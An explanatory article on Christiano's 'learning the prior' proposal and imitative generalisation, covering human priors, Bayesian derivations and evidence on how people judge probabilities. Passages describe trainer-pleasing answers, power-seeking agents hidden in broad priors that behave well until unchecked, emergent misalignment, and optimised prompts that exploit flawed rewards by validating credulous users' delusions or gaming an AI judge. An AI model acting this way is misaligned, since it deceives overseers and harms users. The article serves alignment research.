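# The human prior as an oracle: assuming people judge hypotheses rationally, and what happens when they do not

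## What does it mean to treat a person as an oracle for a prior?

Treating the human prior as an oracle means assuming that people answer well when asked how plausible a hypothesis is. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and an oracle, in theoretical computer science, is a black box that answers every query of a set kind. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, combined the two in learning the prior, his 2020 proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. He wanted machine-learning systems to apply lessons from old data to new cases as a sensible person would, rather than as a neural network happens to, so his scheme asks people how plausible various claims are. He suggested that anyone studying the machine-learning half of the scheme could make this simplifying assumption for now.

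### Priors, likelihoods and inductive bias

Suppose a drawer holds 100 coins, 99 fair and one with heads on both sides, and someone takes one out without looking. The prior probability that it is the two-headed coin is 1 in 100. They toss it five times and get heads every time. The likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, which here is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/32 for a fair one. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. For the two-headed coin, it is about 24% after five heads and about 91% after ten.

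Researchers usually work with logarithms so that multiplication becomes addition. The log prior is the natural logarithm of the prior, measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7. The two-headed coin has a log prior of about −4.6 and "some fair coin" has one of about −0.01, so the two-headed hypothesis starts about 4.6 nats lower. Each head reduces this gap by about 0.7 nats, and the seventh makes the two-headed hypothesis the more probable one.

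Data can overturn a prior like this only where the hypotheses predict different data. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a straight line and also on the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10, and the three points don't favour either answer. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. A learning method that picks the line has an inductive bias towards simple formulas.

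Every method needs such a bias. Neural networks can fit almost any data, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that much cruder tools can too, even histograms, so flexibility cannot explain why networks do well on new cases. A network's bias is implicit and depends on the details of training, such as which solution the optimiser reaches most easily or which has the smallest weights. Christiano called the result a somewhat strange prior, far from the beliefs of a person who had learned from the same data.

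### Huskies on snow

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes (2021) explained the idea with photographs of dogs. The people in her example know dogs in general but cannot name all the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, and want labels for another set, D*. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in D* stand on grass.

Two accounts of the label "husky" fit D perfectly. In the first, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf, and in the second, it is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Since both give the same probability to every label in D, only the prior separates them. If a labeller finds the wolf-like dog a thousand times more plausible, a lead of 6.9 nats, ten thousand more photographs of huskies on snow will not change that lead. Barnes thinks a network's architecture probably does not favour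 the dog over the pixels. A person readily favours the dog, because people have firm expectations about how objects and categories work.

Imitative generalisation, her simplified version of Christiano's scheme, uses those expectations to search for written instructions that people find plausible and that account for the known labels. People then apply the instructions to the new photographs. A labeller who has read the sentence about wolf-like dogs will probably label a husky on grass correctly.

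Barnes concedes that the example is artificial. In practice, one would give the labellers a breed guide or let them look through D and take notes. The scheme is worth the effort only when the pattern is too complicated for people to find that way. The example also favours the human prior, because people are good at visual tasks. They are badly placed to judge the plausibility of claims they cannot follow, and Barnes is much less sure how they would cope with instructions about protein folding.

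### Why a network's bias is a safety problem

A classifier that confuses huskies with snow is a minor problem that a few photographs of huskies on grass would fix. Christiano considered and rejected the argument that slow learning alone is not a safety problem either. According to that argument, if neural networks are what works, both safe and dangerous systems will use them, so a poor prior should hold both back equally.

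One of his reasons concerns what people can check. He called information accessible if people can verify it, or if a model trained on verifiable things would also report it correctly. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even when a model that predicts her words represents her thoughts in detail. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by imagining a society that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Its engineers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get accurate forecasts many days ahead. They can check the forecasts against the sky, but they cannot learn from them why the planets move.

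Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible answers where they cannot. The model could score well either by reporting what its own representations imply or by giving whatever answer the trainers will like. These two policies give the same answer to every question that anyone can check, just as detecting the dog and detecting white pixels give the same result on every snowy photograph. Christiano feared that the pleasing policy might be much simpler to learn. Barnes warns of the same failure, in which models give "human-like" answers even though their own representations imply better ones.

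The damage is worse for a system that serves people than for one that pursues some checkable quantity, which may never need to answer questions whose answers can't be checked. People want money in the bank, not merely a statement that shows money, so a system that serves them has to get those questions right.

Christiano's other reason is that a very broad prior can include hypotheses that contain intelligent agents. Solomonoff induction, the standard theoretical example, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Drawing programs at random is a crude way to guess at the world, and an intelligent agent could do better by thinking before it saw any data. Some of the programs contain such agents, and Christiano argued that these programs could end up with more of the weight than direct descriptions of the world. An agent might predict well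 only because good predictions serve some unrelated goal, and might do something catastrophic once nobody can check. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly argues that many programs will contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the prior and succeed. At least one reply denies that such programs make up most of the prior. Christiano thought the point applied equally well to neural networks, because they too cover a very broad class of hypotheses, but his case for this further step is informal.

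He thought both problems were huge obstructions in theory, but did not claim to know how serious either would be in practice. He preferred a remedy that would not depend on unknown facts about future systems. Experiments since then bear on a weaker claim, that networks generalise by different criteria from people. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found the spread to be predictable. In all twelve settings, the further a prompt was from the training examples in the model's internal representation before training, the less the training affected the model's behaviour on that prompt. This helps in anticipating a network's mistakes, but the distance is measured inside the network, and a person might well judge differently which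 prompts are similar.

One reader of Christiano's proposal asked whether it only relocates the problem, since it also trains networks, to imitate people's judgements. Christiano answered that a strange bias does harm when the new cases differ from the training cases, and that here developers can ask people to judge a random sample of the new cases and train on their answers. Others objected that a model could behave well throughout training and still fail catastrophically on a very rare case. Christiano agreed that sampling guarantees good answers only on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

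### What an oracle is for

Alan Turing introduced oracles in 1939. An oracle machine is an ordinary computer that can also send a question to a black box and get the answer in a single step. How the box works does not matter. It may even solve a problem that no computer can, such as the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

Theorists use oracles to study one part of a problem while treating another part as solved. For instance, a machine with an oracle for the halting problem still cannot decide in general whether machines with the same oracle will halt, so harder problems remain even when the halting problem is treated as solved. Cryptographers replace a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, with an oracle that gives a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. A security proof that uses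 this oracle shows that an attack would have to exploit some peculiarity of the real hash function, but it does not show that the real system is safe.

Christiano's assumption similarly helps locate the cause of a failure. If his scheme fails even when an ideal person answers the questions, the machine learning is at fault, but if it fails only with real people, the problem is their answers.

Recent work on overseeing AI uses "oracle" with a different emphasis. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, model human judgement as an oracle because nobody can see its inner workings. One of their examples is a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken. A careful expert reading would cost too much for a single training label, so they look for ways to verify the output that consult human judgement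 only a few times. Some work of this type, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, treats human judgements as defining what is correct, so the person cannot be wrong. Christiano's oracle, by contrast, is an oracle for a reasonable prior, and a real person can fall short of that. Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allows for this by letting the human oracle answer a small share of questions wrongly.

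### What Christiano assumed

Christiano states the assumption in two sentences in a list of notes on the proposal. He wrote that, for studying the optimisation difficulties, "we can basically treat the human as an oracle for a reasonable prior". He added that researchers would later have to relax this "rationality assumption", as they do in other methods that learn from people.

The optimisation difficulties are serious enough to study separately. Searching over long texts may be far harder than fitting a network directly, and a model that predicts from both a text and a question may be harder to train than one that predicts from the question alone. Researchers can investigate both problems without settling how rational people are.

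A prior can be reasonable without being correct. Christiano left "reasonable" undefined, but the drawer of coins suggests what it requires. Someone who misremembers the drawer as holding two two-headed coins has a prior twice as high as it should be, an error of 0.7 nats, or about one toss's worth of evidence. Someone who rules out two-headed coins has a prior of zero, which no run of heads can change. On this reading, a reasonable prior may be off by modest factors in most places, as long as it excludes nothing important. It also has to put the sensible hypothesis first when the data cannot separate the hypotheses, as with the huskies, because only the prior can then rank them.

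Christiano did not say that people have such a prior or that the scheme would work. He said the proposal was nowhere near a convincing argument for feasibility and might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. He expected another part of the proposal, the attempt to go beyond the human prior through amplification and debate, to remove much of the need to assume such a prior.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that answer its parts. Developers then train a model to imitate the assisted person, and that model can assist with harder questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Training rewards the system that persuades the judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

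With either technique, the background material could grow far beyond what anyone can read. Christiano imagined a library of books about the world, and two models debating what to predict about a new case if everything in the library were true. Each model would cite a few passages, and the person would need to understand almost nothing else.

This makes the questions manageable for a person, but someone still has to answer them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree about some of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before calling a debate-trained system safe, lists "good human input" among its assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate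 also needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Amplification and debate may therefore make the oracle assumption easier to satisfy, but they do not remove it. Christiano himself noted that his scheme requires slightly more of them, because they would have to implement the right prior as well as answer questions correctly.

### Three assumptions in one

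Treating a person as an oracle for a reasonable prior means assuming that the person has a coherent prior, that it is a good one, and that they can report it. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

A person's answers are coherent if they all fit a single set of probabilities that obeys the ordinary rules. If a labeller gives 60% to "huskies look like wolves" and 70% to "huskies look like wolves and have thick coats", no prior matches both numbers, because the longer claim cannot be more probable than a part of it.

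A coherent prior can still be a bad one. If a labeller firmly believes that photographers name their pictures after the scenery, the husky on grass will get the wrong label, even if the labeller's probabilities are perfectly consistent.

Reporting a prior as a number is a separate skill from comparing hypotheses. A labeller may see that the wolf-like dog is a better explanation than the white pixels without knowing whether its log prior is −12 or −15, a factor of 20 in probability. Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask people for such numbers directly. She would instead show them two sets of instructions, ask which is more likely, and fit a model to their answers.

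The questions that follow address these assumptions separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, asking for comparisons helps a person who has a sound prior but cannot put a number on it. It does not help the labeller who believes in scenery, who will compare the two accounts and confidently choose the white pixels.

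## How does the scheme use the person's answers, step by step?

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) builds up to the full scheme through two easier cases. In the easiest, D is a short record of forecasting questions from the past few years, with their outcomes, and D* is a short list of questions about the years ahead. This case needs no machine learning, because an organisation can hire someone to study D, learn what they can from it and forecast each question in D*.

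If D* grows to a million questions while D stays short, the person can still study D but can't answer every question in D*, so they answer a random sample. A network learns from these answers to predict the person's forecasts for the remaining questions. Because the sample comes from D* itself, the person, not the network, does the risky step of applying lessons from the past to the future.

The full scheme applies when D is also too large, since nobody can form an opinion by reading billions of examples. Christiano therefore gives the person Z, a few pages of background material such as rules for extrapolating trends, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The person can judge how plausible Z is, or assume Z is true and predict a single case. They never have to consider two cases at once, because a computer adds up the results across D.

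### The objective

The computer looks for the Z that makes this sum as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over every case (x, y) in D

Prior(Z) is the probability the person gives to Z before seeing D. In the other term, x is a case, such as a photograph or a forecasting question, and y is its known label or outcome. The function f is a network that imitates the person by estimating the probability they would give to y if they saw x and assumed Z was true.

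This is the drawer-of-coins calculation in logarithms, which adds the log prior to the log-likelihood of each observation. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the sum from Bayes's rule, assuming the cases are independent once Z is fixed. Two forecasting questions about the same election would violate that assumption unless Z covered whatever links them.

The network f never trains on the true labels in D. One reader asked Christiano what would stop f from absorbing facts about the data, which would help it predict and make Z unnecessary. He replied that learning such facts would not increase f's reward, because training rewards f only for matching what the person would answer. A fact about the data can raise the score only if it goes into Z, where people can read and judge it. If developers tuned f to fit D directly, they would be training an ordinary network with the usual inductive bias.

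### Four training steps

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes turns the objective into a procedure with three networks.

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are. They also judge how plausible each known label in D is, assuming that a given text is true. Developers train a prior network to imitate the judgements of texts and a likelihood network to imitate the judgements of labels.
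2. A search program looks for Z*, the text with the highest total score according to the two networks.
3. While the search runs, people keep judging whatever candidates it has reached, and developers keep retraining both networks on the new answers.
4. People read Z* and judge possible answers for a sample of cases from D*. A third network learns to imitate these judgements and labels the rest of D*.

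The scheme uses networks because, with a million cases in D and ten thousand candidate texts, a person would otherwise have to make ten billion judgements of labels. Step 3 collects fresh judgements because the search moves away from the texts that people judged at the start. Without them, the prior network would have to extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of text, and the search would favour texts that the network happened to score too highly.

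D* gets its own network for the same reason. A reader worried that the models assisting the person would be trained on D and then used on D*, which would bring back the original problem. Christiano answered that developers should train either separate models for the two sets or one model on both, and should never use a model on D* that was trained only on D.

Several different questions therefore go to a person:

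| Stage | What the person has to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Before and during the search | How plausible is this text? |
| Before and during the search | If this text is true, how plausible is this label for this case in D? |
| During the search (optional) | Can you write a candidate text, or change this one so that it becomes more plausible or fits the data better? |
| After the search | If Z* is true, how plausible is this answer for this case in D*? |
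| After the search, as a check | Would you have given the same answer as the final network? |
| Wherever debate assists the person | Which debater has made the better case? |

Barnes would ask people for comparisons instead of numbers. She described the most thorough version on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI. In that version, a human would judge one debate about the prior of every hypothesis and another about the likelihood of every data point. She called this impractical and would use trained models for most of the judging.

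Christiano's oracle assumption covers only the prior, the first row of the table. The other answers can be wrong even when the prior is right. A labeller with an excellent sense of which texts are plausible may accept that huskies look like wolves and then label a malamute, a similar breed, as a husky. Studying the machine learning alone requires idealising these answers too.

### The huskies in numbers

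Suppose two candidate texts differ only in their sentence about huskies. One describes the wolf-like dog, and the other describes the white pixels. D contains 200 photographs, with every husky on snow as before, and a labeller who follows either text assigns probability 0.95 to the correct label for each photograph. The priors below are invented, but they keep the thousandfold preference for the dog.

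| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Log prior | −11.5 | −18.4 |
| Log-likelihood of D (200 × log 0.95) | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Total score | −21.8 | −28.7 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The scores differ by 6.9 nats, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1, the same as the prior odds. The search picks the text about the dog, and labellers who follow it give "husky" a 95% probability when they see a husky on grass. A Bayesian who weighted both texts by their posteriors would give it 94.9%.

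A different prior would change the answer substantially. If the prior gave the texts equal weight, the weighted probability for the husky on grass would be 48.5%. If it favoured white pixels by 10 to 1, as a network's prior might, it would be about 10%.

Adding one labelled photograph of a husky on grass to D would largely correct this. The text about the dog gives that label 47.5 times the probability that the text about pixels does, a difference of 3.9 nats. The learner that favoured pixels by 10 to 1 would now favour the dog by almost 5 to 1, and would give the correct label a probability of 79% for the next husky on grass. The person's prior is useful when no such photograph exists, or when nobody knows which photograph to look for.

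### When Z describes uncertainty

So far Z has been a single hypothesis, but Christiano also wanted it to be able to express uncertainty. In his example, Z states that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. If Z had to give a single value, such as 2.6, it would make people overconfident. In this version Z is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the search should find the whole posterior rather than its highest point. Barnes told AXRP that the scheme was never meant to produce a point estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the published descriptions are ambiguous on this and hard to interpret concretely as anything but a point estimate.

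Asking for "the prior probability of Z" makes little sense when Z is itself a set of probabilities. What matters is how far Z departs from the person's prior, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write p(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h and q(h) for the probability that Z gives it. Then:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)], summed over all hypotheses

The KL divergence is zero if Z matches the prior and positive otherwise. If Z puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is −log p(h), so the right replacement for the log prior is minus the divergence.

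For the data term, let L(h) be the probability that h gives to the whole of D, and average log L(h) over the hypotheses in Z. The new objective is:

Σ q(h) log L(h) − KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log [p(h) L(h) / q(h)]

Bayes's rule defines the posterior as π(h) = p(h) L(h) / E, where E is the sum of p(h) L(h) over all hypotheses. Putting E × π(h) in place of p(h) L(h) gives:

log E − KL(q‖π)

E does not depend on the choice of Z, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals the posterior. A search that maximises this objective perfectly therefore does what a Bayesian would do with all of D.

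The appendix to Barnes's post prints the KL term with a plus sign. This must be a slip, since the text beside it describes a correct Bayesian update, but code that copied the formula would do the opposite of what she intended, because a plus sign rewards Z for departing from the prior. In the husky example, putting all the weight on the dog would score 11.5 − 10.3, or about 1.3 before rounding, and putting it all on white pixels would score about 8.2, so the search would choose the pixels because people find them implausible.

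The data term has a less visible problem. Christiano wrote that the prediction P(y|x, Z) would itself reflect the uncertainty in Z. The natural way to get such a prediction is to ask the person for one probability per case, averaged over everything Z leaves open. But the derivation needs the average of the logarithms of the probabilities, which generally differs from the logarithm of their average.

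Suppose a coin comes up heads in 60 of 100 tosses, and there are two equally plausible hypotheses, "90% heads" and "10% heads". Every head favours "90% heads" by a factor of 9, and every tail favours "10% heads" by the same factor. With 20 more heads than tails, a Bayesian ends up favouring "90% heads" by 9 to the power of 20, or about 10 billion billion to 1. Scoring each toss by the averaged prediction instead makes the search settle close to a mixture with 62.5% of its weight on "90% heads" and 37.5% on "10% heads". This mixture gives heads a probability of exactly 60% and scores −67.3, against −99.1 for putting all the weight on "90% heads".

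The mixture may look better than the Bayesian's answer, which is now to expect heads 90% of the time, but it keeps the search from adopting the truth. Suppose someone proposes the true hypothesis, "60% heads", with a prior of one in a million. The Bayesian switches to it because its fit outweighs its low prior by about 18 nats. Under the averaged score, moving all the weight to the true hypothesis gives −81.1, which is worse than the mixture, and more tosses will never close the gap because both predict 60% heads on every toss. The search would therefore keep a mixture of two false hypotheses. The scheme avoids this, and reproduces the Bayesian update as Barnes claims, only if people judge each case under each hypothesis separately, or under a sample of hypotheses drawn from Z, and the computer averages the logarithms.

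### Searching over text

Even with a perfect judge, the scheme still needs a way to find Z. When developers train a network, they can calculate which way to nudge each weight to improve the score, but they can't do the same for the words in a text. Changing one word may ruin a sentence, and most strings of words mean nothing.

Christiano suggested that people lead the search by writing candidate texts or proposing changes to the current one, while a generative model learns to imitate their exploration. The search could then move through the model's compact internal representation, where small steps are possible. He also noted that f only has to be accurate near the current Z, so it may not be much harder to learn than an ordinary predictor. He was fairly optimistic about this approach because he thought researchers tend to solve concrete machine-learning problems unless they turn out to be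 impossible.

Language models have since made part of this practical. In prompt optimisation, developers improve a model's performance by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method that produces a written instruction, without the worked examples that some rival methods add. One language model attempts many training cases, a reward function scores the attempts, and another language model uses the attempts and scores to propose better instructions. The method keeps the best versions for the next round. The model that proposes changes does roughly the job Christiano gave to people and their imitators.

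The paper's full title claims that prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. The wider evidence is mixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reviews results in which GEPA performed well with fewer trial runs, and others in which simpler prompt searches or weight training did better, depending on the task. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach a practical alternative to retraining, but finds that existing methods often trade feedback quality against the amount of computing required.

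A search of this kind can discover regularities in data and write them down. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on agents that had to choose actions without seeing which situations were unsafe. The optimiser did not see the unsafe label either, but the prompts it produced described signals that helped to predict that label. A good Z has to describe the regularities in D in the same way.

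Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, compared GEPA with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users brought false or speculative ideas to a chatbot, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. One optimised prompt told the model to debunk the ideas of users who check with professionals and to validate the ideas of users who follow advice without review. Across the three settings, most prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the reward explicitly described the exploit. Models that learned the exploit through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

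The researchers then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. The flawed reward fell, and performance on the real task generally rose. This does crudely what the prior is meant to do, but after the search instead of during it. In the husky case, it would mean deleting the sentence about white pixels and keeping the rest of the guide.

The same experiments also show that relying on readable text may reduce the reward. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, even though the prompts were optimised for reward alone, without a human prior. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Biddulph and Carroll think some strategies may be hard to put into words, but they expect better optimisers to help.

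Readable instructions can have effects that a reader would not foresee. After one deletion, a harmless-looking request to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" still tended to make the chatbot support users' delusions. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised a language-model judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary, although the system became no more precise at identifying defects. These results matter for imitative generalisation because its search uses networks in place of people. A phrase could raise the probability the prior network assigns, or change the likelihood network's output, without affecting a person's judgement in the same way. The fresh judgements in step 3 are the main protection against this.

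None of this tests the scheme itself. A test would need to use people's judgements of plausibility in the search and have a person, or a faithful imitation of one, apply the text. One commenter on Biddulph and Carroll's announcement noticed the similarity to imitative generalisation and said they knew of no empirical work on it. The prompts are also only a few paragraphs of instructions, fitted to a language model that already knows a great deal. Producing them is much easier than writing down everything a network could learn from billions of examples.

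### Matching an ordinary network

Developers will hesitate to use the scheme if its predictions are much worse than those of a network trained directly on D. Barnes took AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a hard case, because writing out everything it has learned as text would be hopelessly inefficient. Even vision is difficult to put into words. In her example, a blind person labelling images of dogs from text alone would need instructions for calculating edges and textures pixel by pixel.

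One short text avoids the problem unhelpfully, by telling the person to copy the output of a particular large network. This text fits D very well, but it leaves people trusting that network on D*, as before. Barnes wanted the human prior on this text to be low enough that a more informative one would score higher.

Because D is so large, the readable text has to fit the labels almost exactly as well as the network does. Suppose the network gives an average probability of 0.95 to the correct labels and the best readable text gives 0.94. Over a million cases, the readable text falls about 10,600 nats behind. To make up the difference, the person would have to judge "trust the network" less plausible than the readable text by a factor of about 10^4600. The prior can decide between texts that fit equally well, but when D is very large it cannot make up for even a slightly worse fit.

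Barnes therefore considered letting Z be a network with written annotations, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. The person can run the network and use its parts without following every calculation. Fit to the data tests some of the annotations, since labellers who rely on an "ear detector" that really detects boats will mislabel the dogs. The prior tests others, since a person should find a network implausible if its "husky detector" responds to snow and takes no input from the detectors for ears, tail or fur.

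This makes the scheme similar to Chris Olah's idea of microscope AI, in which researchers study what a trained network has learned and use the knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Both depend on being able to express everything the network knows in a form people can understand. Barnes said on the podcast that she had an idea of what looked like the right direction, but nothing that seemed likely to work.

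In 2020 Christiano imagined a Z trillions of words long. Another model would produce any word of it on request or, as he preferred, break a complex object into simpler ones until it reached something a person could read. In a later comment he said he had generally moved away from this and now thought Z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the ordinary network, because the network's weights are already a compressed record of what can be learned from D, and Z has to be competitive with that record. He conceded that this seemed really hard and might only restate the original problem. In 2022 Geoffrey Irving similarly said that Z would likely end up being the weights themselves.

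This change makes the oracle assumption much stronger. Most people can say whether a husky is more likely to be a kind of dog or a kind of background, but few have any view, before seeing the data, on how plausible it is that a billion weights and their annotations describe the world correctly. Scoring such a large object is also difficult in itself, even for someone with sound opinions about each part.

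### Faithful imitation

The remaining problems concern the networks that imitate the person. One is that random sampling can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, illustrated this with a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. Suppose each of the model's answers has an independent 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic. The model has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and then about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

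Christiano still thought the scheme made progress, because it would leave developers with only the usual problem of making a model reliable in rare cases. Without it, they could not tell good behaviour from bad on the questions that mattered, so they had nothing to test a model against. He also expected the final model to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool it), for the same reason that existing image classifiers are.

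Rohin Shah went further, objecting that training gives the system an incentive to generalise as people do but does not mean that it will. The imitator could itself be the kind of agent Christiano feared, which seeks power and answers as a person would only while doing so serves that aim. Even a perfect oracle would not prevent this, because the fault would lie in the imitator rather than in the answers it imitates. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees and adds that sampling from "the same" pool is an idealisation, since a deployed model encounters later dates than it saw in training and might learn to recognise when nobody can modify it any more.

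Shah concluded from this that developers will need some way to deal with systems that behave well only as a means to something else. Whatever works might also remove the dangers of a network's prior, and developers could then train networks in the ordinary way without asking people for a prior.

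## Are people's priors reasonable, and can people state them as probabilities?

Developers who ask people for a prior need a way to tell whether it is good enough. Christiano's word "reasonable" could mean at least four things.

A reasonable prior should be coherent, meaning that it follows the rules of probability. The usual argument for coherence is that someone who breaks these rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A reasonable prior should also be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A reasonable prior should also give no hypothesis that could be true a probability of zero, and it should favour hypotheses that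 keep working in new cases. The rules of probability require neither. A labeller who thinks "husky" means white pixels may be coherent, rule nothing out, and have been calibrated on every claim that anyone has checked, yet still favour a hypothesis that fails on new images.

Imitative generalisation can tolerate some incoherence in people's priors. The search compares texts, so if a labeller gives every text a prior probability ten times too high, the search still picks the same text.

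Coherence can even conflict with accuracy. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of someone at a fairground coconut shy who can recall only one throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. Plain counting gives 100% for "hit", 100% for "hit and knocked off" and 0% for "hit but not knocked off". These answers are coherent but far too confident. If the person adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, the answers become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Coherence requires the last two to add up to the first, and they no longer do. But each answer is a more sensible guess than before, so a test of coherence alone would favour the worse answers.

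### Priors inferred from behaviour

People often seem to have good priors when they aren't asked to state them. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked undergraduates to predict a total from a single number, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a man who is now 18 will live. One group of 208 students and another of 142 each answered questions on five topics. The researchers then used real records, such as the takings of 5,302 films, to work out what a Bayesian would predict.

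The best prediction depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Life spans cluster around 75, so a Bayesian predicts that a man of 18 and a man of 51 will both live to about 75. Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune, so the best prediction for a film's total is about 50% more than it has already taken. Applied to life spans, that rule would wrongly predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at fifteen. The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives.

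The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. They were right to add a fixed number of years to the reign so far, but they added too many. When the researchers asked 35 other students for a typical reign, the median answer was 30 years, while the fitted distribution of real reigns has a median of about 16. A Bayesian would add about 6.5 years to the reign so far using the real distribution, and about 12 using the students' distribution.

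When a prior has the right shape but the wrong scale, as here, it is most wrong about improbable events. The students' prior gives a reign of 20 years about three-quarters of the probability it should, which is harmless for ordinary reigns like this one. But it gives a reign of 100 years about 46 times too much probability, an error of 3.8 nats.

A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, points out that these predictions are averages over many people. A crowd can be accurate even when each member knows little, and simple rules of thumb may be enough to explain the results. Each student made only one prediction per topic, so the experiment could not show that any single student knew the whole distribution. This matters less for imitative generalisation than for psychology, because a network trained on many labellers' answers will learn something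 like their average. But averaging helps only where people's mistakes differ, and most of the students overestimated how long pharaohs reigned.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried to recover a prior directly. Their 432 participants saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had one after exposure to it. They then estimated how often the gene would be active without the protein, and how often the protein would switch on a gene that was off (or, for half the participants, switch off a gene that was on). A program used each pair of estimates to generate the data for a later trial, and the process repeated for twelve rounds.

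This technique is called iterated learning. A sample of 32 fragments gives limited information about the estimates behind it, so people's expectations also shape their answers. The influence of the starting values fades with each round, while that of the expectations remains. The mathematics relies on the strong assumption that people answer by drawing a hypothesis at random from their posterior. Estimates of the protein's strength settled by the third round and averaged about 80 out of 100 by the last, whether the chain had started at 30 or at 70. Estimates of the gene's activity without the protein had not settled after twelve rounds, and a simulation suggested that they would need about thirty.

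The recovered prior predicted other people's judgements well. Another 432 participants judged 810 combinations of data, and their average judgements had a correlation with the model's predictions of 0.90 for proteins that switch genes on and 0.91 for proteins that switch them off. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.87 for a model that treated every strength as equally likely, so the recovered prior improved the predictions slightly.

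None of this makes the prior correct. In a third experiment, 360 people considered detectors for a special pencil lead, allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. In all four settings, they gave a high probability to the cause being strong. They gave more middling answers about the psychics than about the detectors, but still leaned towards expecting the psychics to succeed. Some participants were probably going along with the story. Even so, a labeller who expects every named cause to be strong is a poor judge of a text that names many causes.

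In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested whether human priors are useful by altering the graphics of a simple game to hide the clues that players normally rely on, such as what an object is or which things look alike. People finished the original in about two minutes, but some of the altered versions took them more than twenty. General expectations, for example that distinct objects matter, helped more than knowledge of particular items. The test somewhat favors people, because designers make games for human players, which isn't true of data on protein folding.

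### Stated probabilities

People do less well when they have to report what they believe. In *Bounded rationality in structured density estimation*, Teng, Wenliang and Zhang (2023) showed 21 participants a series of dots that came from one to four overlapping clusters, and asked them to draw the distribution. The drawings were close to the true distribution overall, and closer after 70 dots than after 10. But people reported two or three clusters however many there were. They reported more clusters after seeing more dots, even when there was only one cluster, and in that case the extra evidence took them further from the right structure. This is a difficulty for a scheme in which Z may have to describe a distribution and a person has to judge whether its structure is plausible.

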